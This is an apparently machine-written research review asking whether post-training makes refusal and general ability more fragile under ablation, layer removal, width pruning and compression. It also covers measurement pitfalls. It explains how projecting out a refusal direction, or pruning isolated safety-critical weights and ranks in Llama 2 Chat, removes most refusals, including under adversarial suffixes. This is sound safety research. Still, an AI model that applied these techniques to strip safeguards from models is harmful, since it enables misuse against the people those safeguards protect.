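# Does post-training make aligned behavior more or less fragile under component ablation?

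## Base models, post-trained models and what it means to ablate a component

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue enormous amounts of text, and the result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions like it, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines requests for help with serious harm. The resulting model is called an instruction-tuned model or chat model.

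Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network a behavior depends on. They remove one component's contribution, run the model again and measure what changes. A chat model's refusal is fragile if a small removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests but leaves its knowledge and fluency intact. This matters in practice for open-weight models, whose trained weights are published, because anyone can download and modify them. "Aligned behavior" below mostly means refusal of harmful requests, which is what most of the experiments measure.

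### What post-training consists of

Most post-training combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes answers like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. The reward can come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

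The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each training stage of its Olmo models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage. Its conversational version then went through about 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and an RL stage of roughly 105,000 prompts. Even at a thousand tokens each, the SFT examples would amount to less than a thousandth of the pretraining text. The size of a dataset does not determine how deeply it changes a model, however, so this ratio alone does not show that the effects of post-training are shallow.

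The order of the stages varies between developers. OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, DPO and RL, whereas Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, as *Represented but misread* (2026) lists them. The "RL-Zero" line of Olmo 3 applies RL to the base model without any SFT. The conversational Olmo 3 starts its SFT from a checkpoint that SFT had already trained to reason at length, rather than from the base model. Comparing "base" with "chat" therefore combines the effects of several kinds of training, and researchers can separate the effects of each stage only in families with intermediate checkpoints.

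### Layers, heads, neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer each token position has a running vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as a numerical code for the token. A stack of layers then updates it, and each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read the stream, compute something from it and add the result back. In simplified notation from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with x for the stream at the start of a layer:

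x̃ = x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads, each with its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. The MLP works on each position separately and has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

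Since every block adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the initial code and the outputs of all the components. An experimenter can therefore ablate a component by removing its term from the sum. Ablation is messy, however, because every later component reads the altered stream and may behave differently.

Components vary widely in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A direction, by contrast, is a unit vector in residual stream space, and many heads and neurons may write along it at once.

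### Removing and amplifying a component

The simplest method is zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts, so later layers receive a typical value that doesn't depend on the current input. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen text.

For a direction, the experimenter subtracts only the part of the vector that lies along it. If h is the residual stream and r is a unit vector, directional ablation gives

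h' = h − (r·h)r

where r·h is the dot product, the amount of h along r. Take h = (2, 1, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part to remove is 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and h' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new vector has nothing left along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Its third coordinate has not moved at all, because r does not point that way. Arditi and colleagues applied this operation to a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and that turned out to control refusal in chat models.

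Amplification, the opposite of ablation, scales up a component's output or adds a multiple of a direction to the stream. Adding 2r to the same h gives (3.2, 2.6, 3), which raises the amount along r from 2 to 4. Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on the component. Amplification tests whether more of the component is enough to produce the behavior, and a component can pass either test while failing the other.

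### The title question is three questions

To test whether post-training makes general ability more fragile, researchers remove the same components from a base model and its chat version, then compare how much each model's performance drops on tests of knowledge, reasoning or text prediction, which need not involve refusal.

Testing whether aligned behavior is more fragile than general ability in the same model requires only a chat model, not its base model. The test is whether removing a given component reduces refusal more than it reduces competence. The worry about open-weight models rests mainly on this question, since a model that has lost both its safeguards and its competence is of little use to anyone.

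Researchers need several versions of the same model to test whether some kinds or amounts of post-training leave aligned behavior more fragile than others. These could be versions after SFT alone, after SFT and DPO, after longer safety training, or after training intended to withstand tampering.

These questions can have different answers. Post-training could make general ability sturdier and still leave refusal easy to remove, and one recipe could make refusal much harder to remove than another does, with no difference in general ability. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies disappears once it is clear which question each one tested.

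### Why base and chat models are hard to compare

A base model has some refusal behavior for ablation to remove, but not much. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests the Olmo 3 7B base model and its chat version on the same twenty items. With neutral framing, a judge model counted 47.5% of the chat model's answers as refusals, compared with about 26% for the base model, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. These rates cover all the items, without separate figures for harmful and harmless requests. The gap grew to 33.6 points when the prompt described itself as part of an internal safety evaluation, and shrank to 18.6 when it described itself as coming from a live user. Twenty items is a small pilot, but it is enough to show that a model's "starting refusal rate" depends on the prompt as well as the model.

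Prompt format also complicates comparisons between base and chat models. Chat models learn to read conversations in a chat template, which puts special markers around the user's message and the assistant's reply. Base models have mostly not learned this template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produce gibberish. An experimenter can drop the template for both models. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends this as the fairer comparison and found that it made relationships between models 1 to 3% easier to predict. But a chat model without its template is running under conditions it wasn't trained for. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) raises this concern about its own main experiment, which used identical prompts for both kinds of model, and adds a second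 test that gives 21 instruction-tuned models their proper templates. The concern is more serious for refusal, since a chat model may decline less readily when nothing marks the text as a user's request. It therefore makes sense to test both formats and report both sets of results.

### Absolute loss, relative loss and selectivity

Suppose an ablation lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests as in the following table. The numbers are invented.

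| Model | Refuses before | Refuses after | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% |
| Chat | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% |

Absolute loss is the difference between the two rates, and relative loss is that difference divided by the starting rate. By absolute loss, the chat model is twice as fragile as the base model. By relative loss, the base model is more than twice as fragile as the chat model. Both figures are correct, but each measure has a limitation. The base model could never have lost more than 20 points, so absolute loss makes it look less fragile. When the starting rate is low, a change in a few answers produces a large relative loss. On 100 requests, the base model's 75% loss is fifteen answers. Some statistical models use odds instead. The odds of refusal fall by a factor of 4.75 in the base model and 6 in the chat model, so the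 chat model looks more fragile on that scale, as it does by absolute loss.

Selectivity is the loss of aligned behavior divided by the loss of general ability from the same ablation. Suppose accuracy on a general test falls from 50% to 45% in the base model and from 60% to 54% in the chat model, a relative loss of 10% in both. With relative losses, selectivity is 75/10 = 7.5 for the base model and 33/10 = 3.3 for the chat model. With absolute losses, it is 15/5 = 3 for the base model and 30/6 = 5 for the chat model, so the order reverses. High selectivity means that the ablation reduces refusal much more than general ability. A value near 1 means that it reduces both about equally, so the fall in refusal is not evidence about safety training in particular.

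### Controls

Removing any part of a network does some harm, so a study that ablates a supposed safety component also needs to ablate random components of equal size. Li and Subramani looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for each of six tasks, zeroed them, and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Matching both numbers is essential because MLP blocks made up only about 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B but as much as 41% of the important set for a task. A random set chosen without regard to type would consist almost entirely of attention heads.

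When the ablated component is a direction, a random control can be too weak. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length. Projecting it out changes very little, so almost any meaningful direction would look important by comparison. A fair control has to disturb the stream by the same amount as the ablation, and that does some damage of its own. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the stream of Qwen3 1.7B along 50 random directions, matched in size to a push along a direction linked to philosophical talk. Vocabulary diversity fell to 0.65 of normal in both cases. The random pushes left most tasks recognizable, but a joint push of matching size along three meaningful directions sometimes replaced the content of a recipe with placeholder codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs across all prompts, against 6 of 2,400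 for random directions. Comparing the kind of damage was therefore more informative than comparing the amount alone.

General ability needs to be measured separately because large components serve many tasks at once. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and MLP blocks important for one task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 points more than when they removed those important for other tasks (5.4 points when they used a second method to find the components). For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 27 to 29 points. So a drop in refusal after removing a whole block is weak evidence of a safety mechanism unless other abilities held up. Li and Subramani note that their result applies less directly to directions, which may be much more selective than blocks.

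Studies that compare chat models should also match their starting refusal rates on harmful requests, or at least report losses in refusal for models that start from similar rates. Instruction tuning does not guarantee a high refusal rate. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) measured a compliance rate of about 0.7 on harmful requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 before any ablation. The model's developers do not disclose the training pipeline, so outsiders cannot tell whether a difference from another model comes from the post-training method or the amount of safety data.

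Finally, a study needs a way to judge whether a model refused. The simplest is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes two alternatives, a classifier trained to recognize refusals and a general-purpose language model acting as judge, and warns that ready-made classifiers may miss the refusal style of a particular application. In ablation studies, keyword matching can mistake damage for a loss of refusal, because a model broken by the ablation produces incoherent text without "I'm sorry" in it. Arditi and colleagues therefore paired their keyword score with a separate model's verdict on whether the answer contained harmful content. Burnat and Davidson found that keyword matching agreed with their judge model on 97.5% of the chat model's answers but was not useful for the base model, whose answers averaged 433 tokens, compared with 31 for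 the chat model.

Judge models can also disagree about the same answers. Burnat and Davidson re-scored the answers of six models with a second judge, and the chance-corrected agreement between the two judges ranged from −0.24 to +0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. One judge was in effect assessing whether the model had helped with the harmful task, and the other whether the text contained unsafe material. An ablation could easily change one of these judgments without changing the other. The usual checks for broken text also miss some problems. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the standard detectors flagged no degraded output even though vocabulary diversity had dropped to a third of normal.

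### How the choice of ablation changes the finding

An ablated component still produces an output, even if it is all zeros, and later layers respond to it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input, and is the only one of the two that reflects what the component was doing. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it did not encounter in training.

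To isolate the effect of deleting a component, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that harms the model least. They tested it on GPT-2 Small (2019) with sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. For the median component, the loss under this optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation. Most of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from inserting zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the parts needed for one task, likewise reports that zero ablation was too aggressive and that the reduced model had to keep more components to go on working.

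In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric argument for why interventions so easily push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. They proved a general version for almost any shape of activation space and measured the same drift in three common interpretability methods. Some of the drift is harmless because the rest of the network ignores it, but some is what they call pernicious: it activates pathways that the network does not normally use, and these can even produce the behavior the experimenter expected. *Right Answer, Wrong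 Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to rule out because, in a real network, there is no independent record of which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

An ablation that pushes activations far outside their normal range may destroy refusal by damaging the model in general, which makes refusal look more fragile than it is. Amplifying a component may also produce refusals through a mechanism that the unmodified model never uses.

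### Self-repair and the dose of an ablation

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components often make up for part of what the ablated one did. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing an attention head's direct effect with how far the logit of the correct next token falls when the head is ablated. The direct effect is how much the head's own output raises that logit. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have restored 0.3, and the head looks less than half as important as it was.

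Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, sometimes restoring more than the ablated head had contributed. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a rescaling step that keeps the residual stream at a standard size. According to figures in *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally suppress the model's current guess accounted for 39% of the repair in the first known case, in GPT-2 Small. Once the ablation removed that guess, these heads had less to suppress.

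Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, generalize that idea and tie it to the choice of ablation. They gave four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and had the models judge each. One or two neurons in each model, the "core", carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. They then placed every possible setting of a core neuron on a single scale. If the neuron's activation is a on the statement at hand and a' on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a')/2 and contrast Δ = a' − a, then forcing the neuron to a value v delivers the dose

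λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron reads 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one, so that m = 4 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation sets v = 0, which is a dose of −4. This reverses the signal and makes it four times as large, when the experimenter meant to delete it. Mean ablation does better on average if the reference set is balanced, but when Δ is small, even a slight mismatch gives a large dose, up to 5.1 in magnitude in their data. Resample ablation from a balanced pool gives a dose near +1 or −1, with about equal probability. With all three methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

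Between −1 and +1, the later components responded in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 of them and found a reliable slope in 68. Of those, 52 were "counterweights", which push against the core's signal in the intact model and ease off as the signal weakens. On this account, ablation reduces opposition that was already present rather than triggering a repair. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda had noticed explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases checked, although the tasks and models differ too much for this to contradict their figure outright.

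Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their four models, so post-training had not created them. Whether post-training strengthened them depends on how strength is measured, as in the invented table above. One counterweight neuron in Mistral 7B reached a contribution of 1.65 in the base model and 3.00 in the chat model. But the chat model's whole verdict was about seven times as large as the base model's, and its counterweights restored 8 to 11% of what the ablation had destroyed, compared with 24 to 25% in the base model.

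All of this concerns one-word verdicts on simple facts. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that ablating a refusal direction is one of the cases where the same account might hold, but they did not test this. If it does hold, refusal that partly survives an ablation would do so because of components that had suppressed refusal in the intact model, and the amount that survives would depend on a dose that nobody had chosen.

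## Removing layers and width from base and instruction-tuned models

Removing a whole layer is a coarse ablation because it deletes an attention block and an MLP block together. Engineers developed the technique to make models faster. In 2019 Fan, Grave and Joulin introduced LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training so that the finished network still works when some are removed. Men and colleagues, who developed a method called ShortGPT, later argued that ordinary language models also have more redundant layers than researchers had expected.

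How redundant a model's layers appear depends on the test. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others caused sharp drops in school mathematics and code writing. Performance on classification tests is relatively robust to layer removal.

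### Skipping layers in Dream-7B

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped layers in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such models start from noise and refine the whole sequence over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. Dream-7B began as Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, before its diffusion training.

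Goel and colleagues chose which layers to remove by measuring the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer with a similarity near 1 barely changes the stream's direction and is a good candidate for removal. They skipped the layers with the highest similarity, passing the stream through unchanged, but never skipped two adjacent layers. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP).

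| Test | Base, intact | Base, 2 skipped | Base, 4 skipped | Instruct, intact | Instruct, 2 skipped | Instruct, 4 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74 | 75 | 50 | 80 | 73 | 14 |
| MATH500 | 36 | 25 | 18 | 48 | 37 | 15 |
| HumanEval | 64 | 61 | 39 | 62 | 56 | 18 |
| MBPP | 44 | 21 | 35 | 75 | 60 | 28 |

With four layers skipped, the base model keeps 68% of its GSM8K score and the instruct model keeps 18%. The base model also has higher accuracy on all four tests, even though the instruct model started ahead on three of them, so the result holds for both absolute and relative loss. With two layers skipped, neither model is clearly more robust. The base model keeps 101% of its GSM8K score, compared with 91% for the instruct model, but it loses more on MATH500 and MBPP. Its MBPP score drops to 21% with two layers skipped but rises to 40% with three, which suggests a lot of noise.

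This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the experiment was not designed to test instruction tuning. The rule for choosing layers uses each model's own activations, so the two versions may have lost different layers. The rule may also suit one version better. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best set of layers to remove changes if the experimenter then patches the gap with a simple linear map.

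Instruction tuning does not always leave a model this brittle. With four layers skipped, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which was trained by diffusion from the start, kept 87 to 100% of its scores, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept only 37 to 47%. The kind of pretraining therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a model has been post-trained.

Weak evidence suggests that further post-training adds to the brittleness. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) removed layers from instruction-tuned models and from models trained to reason at length. With 20% of their layers removed, the reasoning models lost more than 42% of their performance under each of the four standard layer-selection methods tested. But they took harder, longer tests than the instruction-tuned models, so the two groups differed in both training and tests.

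All of these experiments measured only general ability. A mathematical solution fails if one step is wrong, while refusing a request may not require as many correct steps in a row. Dream-7B Instruct could have lost its arithmetic and kept its refusals, or the reverse.

### Spreading work over more layers

Instruction tuning may leave fewer layers idle, which could explain the Dream result. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for the best route through a network for each question. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3 models and of OLMoE, which activates only part of each layer for a given token. The search tried up to 200 routes per question, skipping some layers and repeating others, and favored short routes that gave the right answer.

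Base models generally worked with shorter routes through their layers than their instruction-tuned counterparts did. In the smaller base models, the skipped layers clustered in a narrow band in the middle of the network, but they were more spread out after instruction tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that tuning makes more of the layers relevant, so fewer can be pruned.

The search had access to the correct answers, which limits what the routes can show. Some of the short routes are probably lucky guesses. On an easy multiple-choice science test, the search reached exactly 95.8% with all six models, including one that started at 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give.

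Even if tuning does spread the work across layers, that does not necessarily make a model robust. Suppose one ten-layer network has two essential layers and eight that do nothing, while in another each layer contributes a tenth of the performance. If an experimenter removes two layers at random, the first network has a 62% chance of losing no performance, while the second always loses a fifth. A rule that looks for idle layers can remove eight from the first network without reducing its performance. But someone who knows where the essential layers are can disable the first network by removing one of them, whereas removing one layer from the second reduces its performance by only a tenth.

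Using layers evenly therefore limits the damage from removing the most important layers, but increases the damage from removing the least important ones. The Dream experiment used a rule that looks for idle layers, so a model with evenly used layers should do worse there. The match is loose, because the imaginary network loses performance steadily, whereas Dream-7B Instruct held up with two layers skipped and then collapsed.

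Real networks have essential layers. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed random sets of six layers from the 24-layer base model Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The intact model scored 7.6. One set included the first layer, and removing it raised perplexity to 204,370. Removing sets without the first layer gave an average of about 350. Borobia and colleagues tested only base models and left the effect of instruction tuning to future work. A direct test of that effect would remove the same random sets of layers from a base model and its chat version, then compare the average damage and how much it varies.

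### Narrowing Llama 3.2

Width pruning keeps every layer but makes each one smaller. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) removed neurons from the MLP blocks of Llama 3.2 1B and its instruct version, leaving attention unchanged. Each of these neurons has two sets of incoming weights. Martra scored each neuron by adding the ranges (highest value minus lowest) of its two sets. He then removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer.

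The table shows scores in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Neurons removed | Model | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base | 10.4 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| None | Instruct | 36.4 | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| 40% | Base | 15.2 | 26.9 | 2.1 |
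| 40% | Instruct | 14.6 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| 60% | Base | 13.7 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| 60% | Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 1.9 |

After the 60% cut, both models score 13.7% on instruction following, which is a rise of 3.3 points for the base model and a fall of 22.7 points for the instruct model. Martra interprets this as the loss of what instruction tuning had added, since the instruct model falls to the base model's level but not below it. On this interpretation, tuning stores its changes in neurons with a small range of weights, which this method removes first.

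The numbers fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which both models were so damaged that they scored about the same on everything. The instruct model's advantage in knowledge and mathematics disappeared too. At the 40% cut, it had lost 60% of its IFEval score but 95% of its GSM8K score, and its MMLU score was close to guessing. By this measure, instruction following was less fragile than general ability.

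The base model's rise on IFEval is also weak evidence that it follows instructions better. At the 60% cut, it scores higher than it did intact, even though its perplexity on Wikipedia text has risen from 11.6 to 323. A badly damaged model can satisfy a rule such as "use no commas" by accident, so part of the shared 13.7% may not reflect instruction following. Lighter cuts to the instruct model could show whether it loses instruction following before knowledge, but Martra's comparison of the two versions covers only the 40% and 60% cuts.

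The result also depends on how Martra ranked the neurons. Under a more standard ranking, by the overall size of the weights, a cut of only 10% ruined the base model. IFEval is closer to aligned behavior than a mathematics test is, but Martra did not measure refusal.

### Compression and safety

Research on compression provides more evidence about safety. Developers compress models mainly by pruning individual weights or by quantization. Pruning sets a share of the weights, often half, to zero throughout the network. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which changes many of them slightly but isn't meant to remove any.

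Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compressed the 7B and 13B Llama 2 base models and Tülu 2, which is Llama 2 after SFT. They tested toxic output, social bias and general ability, but not refusal. Tülu 2 produced almost no toxic text even before compression, so there was little room for improvement. Before compression, the 13B Tülu 2 scored higher than the 13B Llama 2 on a measure of stereotyped answers (8.4 against 7.2), and both scores rose with heavier pruning. Quantization mostly preserved toxicity, bias and performance.

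Xu and colleagues also varied the order of pruning and SFT. They removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B with Wanda, a pruning method that spares weights with large values or large inputs. On MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to instructions from 1 to 10, the unpruned SFT model scored 5.93, the model pruned after SFT scored 3.86, and the model pruned before SFT scored 5.25. Pruning before SFT avoided much of the loss because SFT can train a pruned network to follow instructions.

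For the model pruned after SFT, the MMLU score fell by 51% and the MT-Bench score by 42%, counting only the points above each test's floor. The floor is 25% on MMLU, the score from guessing, and 1 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible grade. Without this adjustment, the losses are 25% on MMLU and 35% on MT-Bench, which makes instruction following look more fragile.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) also compared behavior other than refusal, pruning base and instruct versions of Llama 2 13B to bring out a chosen persona. On a test of wealth-seeking, the instruct version scored 0.5 to 5 points higher than the base version with each of four pruning methods, so instruction tuning evidently did not protect against this kind of change.

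The best evidence on refusal itself comes from work that tested chat models but not their base versions. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) zeroed half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat using two pruning methods. They gave the model 100 harmful requests without its chat template. It complied with 16% of them before pruning, 17% after pruning with Wanda, and 60% after magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Average accuracy on five general tests was 61% with Wanda and 54% with magnitude pruning, so the two pruned models differed far more in refusal than in general ability.

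Pruning with Wanda did make the model more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. When the prompts included text designed to defeat refusal, harmful compliance rose from 9% to 24%, and from 1% to 13% in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Testing a pruned model only with plain requests can therefore miss some of the loss in safety.

The 60% figure needs some caution because magnitude pruning does the most general damage. Chhabra and Khalili also relied on keyword matching, which can count garbled text as compliance. Xu and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their toxicity classifier rated the broken output of heavily pruned models as harmless. The same damage can therefore count as a loss of safety on one measure and a gain on another.

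*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by counting coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent output separately, in models that take images as well as text. Harmful compliance fell after Wanda pruning removed half the weights, but only because more of the output was incoherent. In the pruned model, the genuine refusal rate was 32.5% after ablating 30 supposedly safety-critical components and 32.6% after ablating random components.

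Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a change in the refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99 after quantization, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. Their own figures make this explanation doubtful. Magnitude pruning of Llama 2 and a version of Wanda tuned on refused requests gave nearly the same similarity (0.34 and 0.35), but very different compliance rates (60% and 17%). In both cases the new direction also came from a different layer and token position, which could by itself lower the similarity. The pruned models still had a single direction that controlled refusal, and strengthening the original direction cut harmful compliance by up to 41% in relative terms, with little change in general accuracy.

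The effect of pruning on refusal depends on which parts of the model are removed as well as how much. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) found that after 30% of Llama 2 7B Chat was pruned, the model failed to refuse in 35.3% of cases with an ordinary method, compared with 21.6% with a method that protects the parts most involved in alignment.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did track both refusal and general ability in base and aligned models, but it pruned the weights behind harmful answers rather than compressing the whole network. Pruning, with the loss of general ability kept within a set limit, lowered refusal of harmful requests under attack from 33% to 8% in the Olmo 3 7B base model and raised it in the aligned models.

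## Pruning safety-relevant weights in Llama 2 Chat

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusal depends on and measured how few they could remove before the model stopped refusing. General-purpose compression, by contrast, removes weights without regard to their role in refusal. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, two models from 2023 with publicly available weights and extensive safety training. Both models are now old, but the experiment gave researchers a way to measure "brittleness", and later studies reuse its methods. The paper uses the word "neuron" for a single entry in a weight matrix. This report calls that entry a weight and uses "neuron" only for a unit of an MLP block.

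### Separating refusal from general ability

A model has to understand a request for help with fraud in order to refuse it, so many of the weights that matter for refusal also matter for other tasks. Wei and colleagues therefore scored every weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with normal answers.

Their main score, SNIP, comes from earlier work on pruning. It estimates how much the model's loss L would change if a weight were zero. The loss is −log p(response | prompt), which is low when the model considers the response probable. For the weight W_ij in row i and column j of a matrix, the score is

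I(W_ij) = |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

averaged over the examples. The derivative is the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and setting the weight to zero moves it by its own size, so the product approximates the total change. A weight of 0.02 with a slope of 5 scores 0.1. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant all the way to zero, and it treats each weight separately, so it can miss effects that appear only when many weights disappear together.

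Let S^s(q) be the q% of weights with the highest safety scores and S^u(p) the p% with the highest scores for general ability, or utility. The weights to remove are the set difference

S(p,q) = S^s(q) − S^u(p)

which contains the weights on the first list that are not on the second.

Wei and colleagues also tried removing "ranks". A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and its rank is the number of independent directions the outputs can take, 4,096 for the matrices in the 7B model. They found the directions that account for most of the output when the model refuses, and those that account for most of it when the model answers ordinary instructions. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the utility directions:

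ΔW = (I − Π^u) Π^s W

Here Π^s projects onto the main refusal directions, Π^u projects onto the main utility directions, and I is the identity matrix. The ablated matrix is W − ΔW. For a two-dimensional example, suppose refusal outputs point along (0.6, 0.8) and utility outputs along (1, 0). The part of (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular to (1, 0) is (0, 0.8). The ablation subtracts this part, so an output of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0).

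### How much refusal and accuracy the model lost

Before any removal, the 7B model complied with none of 100 harmful requests and averaged 58% on six tests of language understanding and reasoning. The table gives the range of the best results from a wide search. An adversarial suffix is a string of text optimized to stop the model from refusing.

| Removed from the 7B model | Harmful compliance, ordinary prompts | Harmful compliance, adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
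|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.9% of weights | 6–21% | 94–97% | 54–58% |
| 2–3% of weights | 70–92% | 97–99% | 51–53% |
| 6 of 4,096 ranks | 65–71% | 97–98% | 57–59% |

Removing less than 1% of the weights left most ordinary refusals in place but almost no refusals under attack, in one case with no loss of accuracy. Removing 2 to 3% also eliminated most ordinary refusals. Results for the 13B model were similar.

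Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that matter for utility. Refusal disappeared, but average accuracy fell to about 35%, close to the 37.5% expected from guessing on six tests, three with two options and three with four. This ablation has a selectivity of about 1, so the evidence that refusal is especially fragile comes only from the ablations that separate refusal from utility.

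Those ablations lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%. The intact model scored only 20.5 points above guessing, so the 7-point drop represents about a third of its measurable ability. With 92% of refusals gone, selectivity is about 2.7. Removing ranks was far more selective. In one case, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

A component that carries information about harm may still have little to do with refusal. For about half of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads, a simple classifier could use the head's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the highest classifier accuracy led to less harmful compliance than removing the isolated weights, when the model's general accuracy was the same.

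Wei and colleagues then measured how much the two lists of important weights overlap in each layer, dividing the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was smaller in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, for both weights and ranks, so refusal is probably easier to separate from general ability in the MLP blocks.

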